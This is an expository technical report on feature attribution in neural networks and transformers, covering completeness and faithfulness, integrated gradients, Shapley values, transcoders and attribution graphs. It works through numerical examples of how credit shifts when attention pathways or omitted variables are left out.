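# Faithfulness and completeness of feature attribution when causal pathways are left out

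## What do attribution, completeness and faithfulness mean?

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine learning model by dividing the credit for that output among features. An attribution method takes a model and one input, and returns a number for each feature. The features can be parts of the input, such as the pixels of an image, the words of a prompt or the entries on a loan application. They can also be directions in the network's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) that represent concepts. Developers use attributions to debug models, and interpretability researchers use them to work out how a language model arrives at an answer.

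No attribution method counts every route by which a feature can influence an output. A method may miss a route that runs through an unrecorded variable or through a computation it holds fixed, and its scores can still add up exactly. How much this matters depends on what one wants from the scores, which is hard to state clearly because the terms are ambiguous. Researchers use "completeness" for at least three different properties and "faithfulness" for at least two.

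### Credit in a linear model

Take a model with three inputs,

$$f(x) = 10 + 2x_1 + 3x_2 - x_3,$$

and the input (4, 1, 5), which gives an output of 16. For linear models, practitioners regularly multiply each coefficient by the value of its input, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan note in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The products are 8, 3 and −5. They sum to 6, which is the output minus 10, and 10 is what the model returns when every input is zero. The all-zero input serves here as the baseline, the reference point that stands for the absence of the features.

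The scores depend on the baseline. With a baseline of (1, 1, 1), where the output is 14, each attribution is the coefficient times the input's difference from the baseline. The attributions are 6, 0 and −4, which sum to 16 − 14 = 2. The second input now gets no credit, although the model is the same. Both lists of scores are correct, since each explains the change in output from a different baseline.

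An attribution is a number that measures how much one feature contributed to an output, under stated rules. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, sort the rules into five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference to compare the input with, which path to follow from the reference to the input, which altered inputs count as nearby, and which quantity to conserve while passing credit back through the layers. They conclude that no method is free of assumptions. The choices matter in practice. In a comparison they cite of six methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

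### Additive completeness

For a neural network, the gradient (the slope of the output with respect to an input) is the natural substitute for a coefficient, but it can fail badly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-input network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the function is flat beyond x = 1. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero, so none of the change is attributed to x, even though x alone caused it.

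Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example the slope is 1 for half of the way and 0 for the rest. The average is ½, the distance is 2, and x receives the full credit of 1. In general the method satisfies the axiom of completeness,

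$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x'),$$

which follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. It also gives zero to any input on which the function does not depend, and it gives identical scores to two networks that compute the same function in different ways. The 2017 paper went further and argued that these and similar axioms single the method out. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, replaced them with new characterizations that rest on additional axioms.

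The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint cost or gain among players. Let v(S) be the value of the game when only the players in the set S take part, and N the set of all players. Player i receives

$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

This amounts to adding the players one at a time in a random order and crediting each with the average change it makes on arrival. For a model, the players are the features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. *Efficiency* is the axiom that the shares sum to v(N) − v(∅), the total gain over the empty set. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency and three other axioms, which *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) describes in words: interchangeable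 players receive equal shares, the shares are linear in the value function, and a player who never changes anything receives nothing.

Completeness and efficiency both require the attributions to sum to the output, or to its difference from a baseline. This report calls that shared requirement *additive completeness*. The requirement is weak, since a rule that always assigned the entire difference to the first input would meet it. Serious methods can also meet it and still disagree. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients attributes the whole output to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path. The Shapley value assigns ½ to each input, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs have changed from their baseline values. Both sets of attributions sum to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between them somewhat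 subjective.

### The parts of a transformer

If an attribution method is designed to give the same scores to any two networks that compute the same function, those scores cannot distinguish between the networks' mechanisms. To study mechanism, researchers therefore attribute to features inside the network, which for language models is a transformer.

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, the logit, for each possible next token. At every token position it carries a vector, the *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this vector as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. In most models each block of the network makes two additions to it:

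$$x_{\mathrm{mid}} = x_{\mathrm{pre}} + \sum_{\text{heads } h} \mathrm{attn}_h(x_{\mathrm{pre}}), \qquad x_{\mathrm{next}} = x_{\mathrm{mid}} + \mathrm{MLP}(x_{\mathrm{mid}}).$$

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the final vector is exactly the sum of one contribution per component, which makes additive attribution well suited to transformers. A normalization step complicates the arithmetic by rescaling the vector before each layer. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, or *neuron*, then multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the residual stream.

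Attention heads move information between positions, and each head contains two separable parts. The *QK circuit* determines where the head attends: it compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier one, and turns the matches into weights A that sum to 1. The *OV circuit* determines what the head moves once it attends. The output at position i is

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_O W_V\,x_j,$$

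with A from the QK circuit and the matrices W from the OV circuit. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the division with a one-layer model that completes "keep … in" with "mind". The QK circuit makes "in" attend back to "keep", and the OV circuit raises the logit of "mind" wherever a token attends to "keep". The factoring has a cost. If the same head also supports "keep … at bay", it must raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" as well.

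If we record the attention weights A and hold them fixed, the head becomes a linear function of the residual stream, so attribution through it is easy. The attribution then leaves out the QK circuit.

### Internal features and the tools that find them

Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts, so single neurons often make poor internal features. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) describes a neuron that responds to both Japanese city names and gene names. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them.

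A *sparse autoencoder* is designed to undo the mixing. Its encoder maps an activation vector to a much longer vector of features, nearly all of them zero on any given token, and its decoder rebuilds the original vector from the few that are active. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on feature activity. The resulting dictionary describes what the activations contain at one point in the network, but not how the network computed them.

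A *transcoder* has the same form and a different target: from the input of an MLP layer it predicts the layer's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}},$$

and train it to minimize ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where λ sets the price of activity. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output. The direct contribution of one feature to a feature in a later layer, at the same token, is then the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. Only the activation depends on the prompt. The dot product is a fixed property of the weights, so one can study a connection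 without choosing examples. One feature in the small model GPT-2, for instance, had its strongest direct connections from the tokens "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European surnames.

A *cross-layer transcoder* reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use it to build a *replacement model*, which is the original network with its MLP layers swapped for transcoder features. From this model they derive an *attribution graph* for one prompt, whose edges give the linear effect of each feature on later features and on the output. Whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct goes into *error nodes*, which feed other nodes but have no explained inputs. In a joint review of circuit research published on Neuronpedia, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen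 compare such graphs to execution traces. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

Researchers do not yet know how much of a transcoder corresponds to anything in the model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 open-source transcoders and found that many features are near-copies of single neurons. These near-copies account for around half of feature activations in late layers. The remaining features often represented interpretable concepts, but they varied more between training runs and did not match the MLP's Jacobian, the table of its local slopes. A feature with a clear label may therefore be a product of the transcoder's training.

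### Direct, indirect and total effects

A causal graph draws variables as nodes and direct influences as arrows. In the linear example of *Enhancing Causal Effect Estimation with Diffusion-Generated Data* (2025), X₂ affects X₄ both directly and through X₃. The *direct effect* is the coefficient on the arrow from X₂ to X₄. The *indirect effect* is the product of the coefficients on the path through X₃, and the *total effect* is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. With coefficients of 1 on the direct arrow and 2 and 3 on the path through X₃, the direct effect is 1 and the total effect is 7. Someone who reports only the direct effect reports it correctly but leaves out the indirect effect, which is 6 of the 7.

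Direct and indirect effects need more careful definitions in nonlinear systems, which Judea Pearl gave in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), a paper first published in 2001. Suppose a cause X changes from an old value to a new one, and a mediator M carries part of its influence on Y. The natural direct effect is the change in Y when X takes its new value but M keeps its old one. The natural indirect effect is the change in Y when X keeps its old value but M takes the value it would have had under the new X. These two effects need not sum to the total effect. For example, let Y = X × M and M = X, and move X from 0 to 1. Y rises from 0 to 1, so the total effect is 1. But the direct effect is 0 because M stays at 0, and the indirect effect is 0 because X stays at 0. Y changes only when X and M change together. An attention head also multiplies two factors, the attention weight and the information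 the head moves.

Sarpong and Commey point out that most attribution methods compute associations relative to some reference distribution, so attributions are not automatically causal effects. Within a network, however, a researcher can intervene directly on any activation. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to an average or to its value on another input, and measures the change. *Activation patching* copies an activation from one run into another, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) treats it as a kind of ablation. Node patching replaces everything a component sends onward, while edge patching replaces only what one chosen later component receives from it.

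What a patch tests depends on its direction. Suppose the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the answer "Paris". Copying from the corrupted run into the clean run tests whether the original activation was necessary for that answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls the first denoising and the second noising, and warns that they are not symmetric. If two components can supply the same information, either one may be sufficient while neither is necessary.

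### Three kinds of completeness and two of faithfulness

*Circuit completeness* differs from additive completeness, which is about what the attributions sum to. A subnetwork, or circuit, is complete for a task if it contains every component that does the task, including backups. A circuit that contains only one of two interchangeable heads may reproduce the model's answers perfectly and still be incomplete.

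The third usage is for attribution graphs, for which Ameisen and colleagues compute two scores. The *completeness score* is the average share of each node's input that comes from nodes other than error nodes, with influential nodes counting for more. The *replacement score* is the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that passes through no error node. The replacement score is stricter because one error node anywhere on a long path excludes the whole path. For one example prompt, graphs from a cross-layer transcoder and from per-layer transcoders had nearly equal completeness scores, 0.80 and 0.78, but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. Neither score measures whether the circuit includes idle backups.

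*Behavioural faithfulness* means that the explained parts reproduce the model's output. With the largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on half of their test prompts. Adding the reconstruction errors back in and freezing the attention patterns makes the output match exactly on any single prompt, but this match is guaranteed by construction, so it is not evidence about the model's mechanism.

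An explanation is *mechanistically faithful* if it uses the same intermediate steps as the model, so that interventions on both have matching effects. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting algorithms, many of which produce the same sorted list by different steps. Olah traces the concern to the move from sparse autoencoders, which model what a network represents, to transcoders, which model what it computes. A substitute with the wrong steps may do well on familiar data but generalize differently. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the original model and the error-corrected replacement model in the same way, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), and the discrepancies grew over the following layers.

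### An exact sum that misdescribes the model

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A model takes two inputs, x and y, and returns y², so it never uses x. In the data, (1, 1) and (1, 2) are common and equally frequent, while (5, 5) is very rare, so the average output is about 2.5. The task is to explain the output of 25 for the input (5, 5).

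Suppose the method handles an unknown input by averaging the model's output over all data points that agree with the known inputs. With nothing known, the average is 2.5. Once x = 5 is known, only the pair (5, 5) remains, and the average rises to 25. Learning y afterwards adds nothing. In the opposite order, y gets all the credit and x gets none. Averaging the two orders gives each input 11.25, so the attributions sum to 22.5, the output minus the initial average, but half of the credit goes to an input that could take any value without changing the output.

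The error comes from the rule for absent inputs, which lets a correlation in the data affect an explanation of the model. Replacing absent inputs with fixed baseline values instead gives x a score of zero. The problem also occurs outside contrived tables. In a linear model of diabetes progression that Sundararajan and Najmi fitted, seven of the ten inputs had no influence on the prediction, but the averaging method still gave them nonzero scores.

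### What an attribution can leave out

The simplest omission is an input that nobody measured. If income and education both predict loan repayment and tend to go together, a model of repayment that lacks income will attribute part of income's effect to education. Statisticians call this *omitted-variable bias*, the error in one variable's estimated effect when a related cause is missing from the analysis. Similarly, a method that ignores a causal link between two measured inputs cannot separate direct effects from indirect ones.

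An attribution for a transformer may leave out how the attention pattern was computed. Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" and found that the word "National" had minimal influence on the output. They suspect that the word acts mainly by changing where the model attends, which their graphs do not explain. The attribution also misses activity that the transcoder could not reconstruct. In the largest transcoder they trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from 2024, the normalized reconstruction error was 21.7%.

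Intermediate steps can disappear even when the reconstruction is good. On a prompt about Copenhagen, per-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven similar features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer transcoder collapsed the chain into features at the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model uses the chain, the graph misrepresents how the model computes its output.

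Redundant routes are harder to notice, because a backup route may do nothing on a given prompt. A component can also look unimportant because another one has taken over its role. For example, Elhage and colleagues mention that an attention head might have a weight of zero only because a second head attends to the same token and does the same thing.

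## Where does the credit go when a pathway is left out?

Researchers usually apply feature attribution to a network that has finished training. Leaving a pathway out of the attribution changes how credit is assigned but not what the network outputs, whereas leaving a variable out of a regression changes the fitted model. The omitted pathway's credit may move to the remaining pathways, end up in a residual or bias term, or disappear from the total. It may also have been hidden before the omission because the pathway's effect cancelled another's.

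### One attention head, worked through

Consider an attention head that attends to two positions, with values 4 and 0. The scores, which are the query-key matches before the softmax, are s = ln 3 and 0. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, so the weights are 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 3. If the second position stays at zero, the output depends on only two numbers, the value v and the score s of the first position:

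$$f(v, s) = v\,\frac{e^s}{e^s + 1}, \qquad f(4, \ln 3) = 3.$$

The score comes from the QK circuit and the value from the OV circuit. Since f(0, 0) = 0, attributions that satisfy additive completeness with a zero baseline must sum to 3.

With the weights held fixed, the head just multiplies v by 0.75. The value gets a credit of 3 and the score gets 0.

*Gradient times input* multiplies each slope by the value of its input. The slope with respect to v is 0.75, and multiplying by 4 again gives 3. The slope with respect to s is 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75, and multiplying by ln 3 gives about 0.82. The sum is about 3.82, which is more than the output of 3.

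Integrated gradients calculates the value's credit using the average attention weight along the path from (0, 0), which is ln 2/ln 3, or about 0.63. The value gets 2.52 and the score gets the remaining 0.48.

The Shapley value averages each input's contribution over both orders in which v and s can be added. If v is added first, the output rises from 0 to 2, because equal scores split the attention evenly, and s then adds 1. If s is added first, it adds nothing, and v then adds 3. The averages are 2.5 for v and 0.5 for s.

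Finally, one can intervene by setting s or v to zero. Removing s lowers the output by 1, and removing v lowers it by 3. The two drops sum to 4 because both include the part of the output that needs s and v together.

| Rule | Value | Score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights held fixed | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 0.82 | 3.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.52 | 0.48 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
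| Removing one input at a time | 3 | 1 | 4 |

### What happens to the missing credit

Holding the attention weights fixed moves the score's credit to the value. The head would output 2 with even attention, and the score raises this to 3, but the value receives credit for all 3. The total is still correct, so checking it doesn't reveal that credit has moved.

An analyst could instead credit the value with the 2 that it delivers under even attention, and enter the other 1 as unexplained. The omission is then visible as a residual. Error nodes in attribution graphs are entries of this kind. Gradient methods have a similar term, which Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, made explicit. For a ReLU network with biases b they prove that

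$$f(x) = \nabla_x f \cdot x + \nabla_b f \cdot b,$$

so the output splits exactly into a part for the inputs and a part for the biases. For other nonlinear functions, they treat whatever the input gradient misses as an *implicit bias*. In the attention head this bias is 3 − 3.82 = −0.82. Bias terms can also absorb everything. In the earlier example of 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the formula assigns the full output to the constant 1 and nothing to x. Srinivas and Fleuret prefer this to integrated gradients because it needs no baseline, but it won't help someone who wants to know which input mattered.

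If nobody reports the residual, its credit disappears from the total. Normalization layers can lose nearly all of it. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the activations and divides by their standard deviation, so doubling every activation leaves the result almost unchanged, and the slope in that direction is close to zero. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, show that gradient times input passes back only the fraction

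$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]},$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, about 0.001% of the credit survives.

Attention loses credit in a similar way when it saturates. If the score in the example rises from ln 3 to 10, the weight becomes 0.99995 and its slope is nearly zero. Gradient times input then gives the score about 0.002, although setting the score to zero would still halve the output. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports this failure in attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch by multiplying the change in an activation by the gradient. In the language model Pythia-12B, the method ranked many queries and keys far too low, often ones whose replacement changed the attention weights a lot. The paper's fix is to recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only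 for the steps after it. In the example, setting the score to zero lowers the weight from 0.99995 to 0.5, and multiplying this change by the value of 4 gives the correct drop of 2.

At the original score of ln 3, the error is smaller. The gradient predicts that setting s to zero will lower the output by 0.82, and the true drop is 1. Adding a second-order term, which accounts for the curvature of the softmax, changes the predicted drop to 1.05. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) tests this type of correction, applying it only to components that a diagnostic flags. On Gemma-2-2B, the diagnostic flagged 19% of components, and correcting them reduced the median error by 30%. On Pythia-410M, it flagged 7%, and correcting them reduced the median error by 10%.

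In the remaining case, a feature's effects through two pathways cancel. Suppose that an earlier feature, when active, raises the value from 4 to 6 and lowers the score from ln 3 to 0, which reduces the weight from 0.75 to 0.5. The output is 6 × 0.5 = 3, the same as before, so the feature appears to do nothing when we measure its total effect. If we leave out the pathway through the score by holding the weight at 0.75, the feature appears to add 1.5, a contribution that the total effect hides.

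Cancellation also magnifies small errors. If a component has a direct effect of 1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90, its total effect is 0.10. Estimating the indirect effect as −0.999 is an error of only 11%, but it reduces the estimated total to 0.001. Kramár and colleagues' method, GradDrop, reduces this problem by deliberately leaving routes out. It blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates, so two opposing routes cannot cancel in every estimate. They highlight three components whose estimates GradDrop improved. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as expected if cancellation caused the error. The third had no direct effect, so the same explanation does not obviously fit it.

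### How credit reaches the queries and keys

To send credit to the QK circuit, a method has to differentiate the softmax. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, give the derivation. Fix the position i from which the head attends, and let c_k be the amount that the value at position k would add to the target logit if it received all the attention. The head then contributes

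$$S = \sum_k \alpha_{ik}\,c_k,$$

where α_ik is the attention weight. When the score s_ij rises, the weight on position j grows and the other weights shrink:

$$\frac{\partial \alpha_{ik}}{\partial s_{ij}} = \alpha_{ij}\,(\mathbf{1}[j=k] - \alpha_{ik}).$$

Substituting this into the derivative of S gives

$$\delta_{ij} = \frac{\partial S}{\partial s_{ij}} = \alpha_{ij}\Bigl(c_j - \sum_k \alpha_{ik}\,c_k\Bigr).$$

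Raising a position's score therefore helps only if its value is better than the weighted average of the values the head already reads. In the example, the average is 3, so the first position has δ = 0.75 × (4 − 3) = 0.75 and the second has δ = 0.25 × (0 − 3) = −0.75. The δs always sum to zero because adding the same number to every score leaves the weights unchanged.

The score is itself a product, s_ij = q_i · k_j/√d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors. Leaving aside the rotation that many models apply to encode position, the chain rule gives

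$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial q_i} = \sum_j \delta_{ij}\,\frac{k_j}{\sqrt d}, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial k_j} = \delta_{ij}\,\frac{q_i}{\sqrt d}.$$

A key also receives such terms from every other position that attends to it. If all positions hold the same value, every δ is zero and the queries and keys get no credit, which is reasonable because where the head attends makes no difference. But δ also approaches zero when one weight approaches 1, which is the saturation problem again.

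Multiplying these gradients by the query and the keys gives 0.82 for each, since each is a full factor of the score. Adding the value's 3 brings the sum to 4.65. Ali and colleagues prove more generally that, for centred inputs, the sum differs from the output by twice the covariance between the scores and the values under the attention weights (here, 2 × 0.82). In a transformer they trained to classify handwritten digits, the summed attributions were almost anticorrelated with the output.

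Jantsch and colleagues avoid the double counting by giving each path a share of the credit, with shares that sum to 1. Their default is one half for the value and one quarter each for the query and the key. In the example, the value, query and key receive 1.5, 0.21 and 0.21, a total of 1.91. The other 1.09 goes to an implicit bias in the softmax. Even when all scores are zero, the softmax returns weights of 0.5, so part of every weight does not come from the scores.

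Ordinary bias parameters have a similar effect. Many methods in this area are forms of *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which starts with the output and passes credit back one layer at a time, in proportion to what each input contributed. Suppose a neuron's inputs contribute 2 and its bias contributes 1. The inputs receive two thirds of the neuron's credit and the bias absorbs the rest. With inputs of 4 and a bias of −1, the inputs receive four thirds of the credit, more than the neuron had. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, note that the token scores in LRP sum exactly to the logit only if all the model's biases are zero. They suggest setting the biases to zero to check that the code is correct.

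These losses add up over a deep network. On 200 factual prompts, Jantsch and colleagues found that the softmax biases absorbed about 2.3% of the credit per layer. At the input, the normalized gap between the summed scores and the target logit averaged 0.73, compared with 1.01 for gradient times input.

### Dividing a product is a matter of convention

The output of 3 is the product of a value and a weight, and it falls to zero if either factor does. The head itself doesn't determine how much of the 3 belongs to each factor, so every method needs a rule. Arras and colleagues compare two rules common in LRP. One gives all the credit to the signal (here the value) and none to the gate (here the attention weight), which amounts to holding the weight fixed. The other gives half to each and is part of AttnLRP, a version of LRP that also propagates credit through the attention weights. The same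 choice arises in gated MLP layers, which most recent language models use, because they multiply one projection of the input by another.

When credit is split equally at each multiplication, the result depends on how the calculation is written. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network first multiplies 2 by 3, the last step gives 12 to the factor 4 and 12 to the pair, so the three factors get 6, 6 and 12. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, they get 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same and the credits sum to 24 in both cases. Setting any one factor to zero lowers the output by 24 under either grouping. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value, with a baseline of zero, give 8 to each factor.

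AttnLRP's softmax rule conserves credit according to You et al., but Arras et al. disagree. The worked example supports Arras et al., because only 0.41 of the 1.5 that equal splitting gives to the attention weight reaches the score.

UNPACK, the method in *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026), instead splits an attended position's credit equally among the query, the key and the value. In the example, the value would get 1 and the score 2, which again sum to 3. Rules whose credits sum exactly therefore give the value anything from 1 to 3.

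No single split has worked best in experiments. Jantsch and colleagues varied the share of credit sent along content paths (values and the corresponding MLP projections). Rankings of input tokens were best with a share of 50–70%, while rankings of attention heads and neurons were best at around 20%, with most of the credit going to queries, keys and gates. The team chose 50% as a compromise.

One advantage of holding one factor fixed is that the head becomes linear, so two earlier components that wrote 3 and 1 of the value of 4 receive 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 and 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, whatever order they arrive in. The calculation also takes little compute. Ali and colleagues have the software treat the attention weights and the normalization factor as constants, then run ordinary gradient times input. Chen and colleagues fix the attention weights and the MLP activations at their observed values. This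 turns the whole model into one graph, from which they read component interactions, multi-step paths and token scores. Fixing the weights may also often lose little of the effect. In one set of measurements in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), freezing them preserved 0.90 of the effect of patching a model's whole internal state.

### Why an exact sum is not evidence of faithfulness

Additive completeness is a single equation, so with n features it leaves n − 1 of the attributions free. In the example, fixed weights, integrated gradients and the Shapley value all satisfy it but give the score different amounts of credit. Checking the sum would mislead here, because fixed weights pass while giving the score no credit, and gradient times input fails while following both routes. An error in the total can show that credit has disappeared or been counted twice, but a correct total cannot rule out that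 credit moved to another route or that two routes cancelled.

*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that when software approximates integrated gradients with a finite number of steps, the completeness error (the error in the sum of the attributions) equals the numerical integration error. In the example, a single step at the midpoint of the path gives attributions of 2.54 and 0.51, which sum to 3.05, an excess of 0.05. More steps remove the excess, but they don't show that the baseline or the straight path was a sensible choice.

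You et al. trained two small attention networks without a softmax to recognize handwritten digits. The networks computed the same function but multiplied their matrices in a different order. Integrated gradients gave identical attributions for both, as its axioms require, but these attributions had a correlation of −0.37 with the effects of removing each pixel. Removal is not a neutral standard, since blanking a pixel can make an image unlike anything in the training data, and removal effects count joint contributions more than once. Still, the result shows that a method can satisfy its axioms and rank inputs very differently from the way an intervention ranks them.

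Completeness also conflicts with another natural requirement, that the scores depend only on the linear rule the model applies at the input. Srinivas and Fleuret consider a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both exceed 1. At (1.5, 1.5) and at (4, 4), the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives (2.5, 3.5) at the first point and (10, 6) at the second, so the input with the higher score changes even though the local rule is the same. They prove that, for piecewise-linear functions in general, no set of input scores can meet both requirements. Integrated gradients can be defended on the grounds that its scores are meant to explain the whole path from the baseline, and x₂ does matter more at the start of that path. But the scores then don't describe what the model is doing at the input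 itself. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) drops completeness as a requirement, calling it overly restrictive.

A method can be useful even if its scores don't sum exactly to the output. The scores of Jantsch and colleagues sum to a value far from the target logit, but across the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they had a correlation of 0.80 with the effects of activation patching on a task that requires choosing the right name to complete a sentence. Conserving credit also doesn't make scores causal. UNPACK conserves credit at each step, except that it loses some when positive and negative contributions cancel by more than a set amount. Chen and colleagues warn that its scores measure contribution, not causal effect. In GPT-2 small, it gave high credit to components in the first layer whether or not the prompt contained a similar name-completion task.

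Sarpong and Commey argue that when two methods disagree, asking which one is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. This is true of the choice between 0.48 and 0.5 for the score in the example, but less true of the choice between 0.5 and 0, because whether the score affects the output is a factual question that we can answer by setting the score to zero.

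## What happens when a relevant input, or a causal link between inputs, is missing?

A cause can be missing from an attribution because the model never received it, or because the explanation leaves out an input the model uses. In the first case, the attribution can describe the model accurately but still be wrong about the world. In the second, it describes the model inaccurately, and anyone who can run the model can show this by changing the omitted input and seeing the output change.

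To put numbers on the earlier loan example, let y be an applicant's repayment score, x education and z family income, all measured as differences from the average applicant. The true relationship is

$$y = 2x + 3z,$$

and education partly predicts family income: z = 0.5x + u, where the noise u is uncorrelated with x. An applicant with x = 4 and z = 2 has a score of 14.

If the lender never recorded family income, the regression has to manage with education alone. Substituting for z gives

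$$y = 2x + 3(0.5x + u) = 3.5x + 3u,$$

so the fitted slope is 3.5. The model predicts 14 for this applicant, which is exactly right, and with a baseline of zero it attributes all 14 to education. This is a correct account of the model, whose prediction rises by 3.5 when x rises by 1. It is a wrong account of repayment, where education contributes 8 and family income contributes 6. The omitted-variable bias in the slope is 1.5, the effect of the omitted variable (3) times the slope that predicts it from the included one (0.5). If either factor is zero, there is no bias.

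Suppose the model receives both inputs and computes 2x + 3z. The output is again 14. An explanation that lists only education, and fills in the family income typical of people with that education, also attributes 14 to education. This time the attribution is wrong about the model, because raising x alone by one unit adds only 2. We can correct it by testing the model, or at least report 8 for education and 6 as a residual. Testing won't help with the first model, because it has no income input to vary. Correcting that attribution requires new data or an assumption about what is missing.

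Whether 3.5 is the correct effect of education also depends on the direction of causation. The equation for z predicts income from education, and it could hold whichever one causes the other. If z were the applicant's own later income, an extra unit of education might add 3.5, with 2 coming directly and 1.5 through income. But z in this example is family income, which usually comes before education, so z affects x and an extra unit of education adds only 2. The regression of y on x is the same in both cases.

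Leaving a cause out of the model can also make an explanation less faithful to the model itself. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) reports an early result of this kind for LIME, which explains one prediction by fitting a linear model to the original model's predictions on altered copies of the input. The study compared how often the two models agreed for two groups in a simulated population. For a neural network, the gap in agreement between the groups was 0.09 percentage points when the inputs included a covariate with a strong effect on the outcome, and 1.55 points when they did not. For logistic regression, which is easier to approximate with a linear model, the gap barely changed (0.07 and 0.06 points). These gaps are small, and they concern only one explanation method.

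### Neural networks absorb what they can infer

Neural networks often rely on associations that hold in the training data but do not reflect the effect of interest, which researchers call *shortcut learning*. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that this is omitted-variable bias. They assume that the average outcome, given an input X such as an image and a covariate Z such as age, is a sum of separate effects:

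$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, Z] = \beta_0 + f_X(X) + f_Z(Z),$$

where both effects average zero. Their first theorem gives the function that a network trained on X alone will approach if it minimizes squared error:

$$g^*(X) = f_X(X) + \mathbb{E}[f_Z(Z) \mid X].$$

The best prediction from X is the average outcome given X, and averaging the equation above over Z leaves these two terms (plus the constant). The second term, the bias, is the part of the covariate's effect that one can predict from the image. It vanishes only if this prediction is zero for every image, which is the case when X and Z are independent. In the lending example, the bias is the average of 3z given x, or 1.5x, as before.

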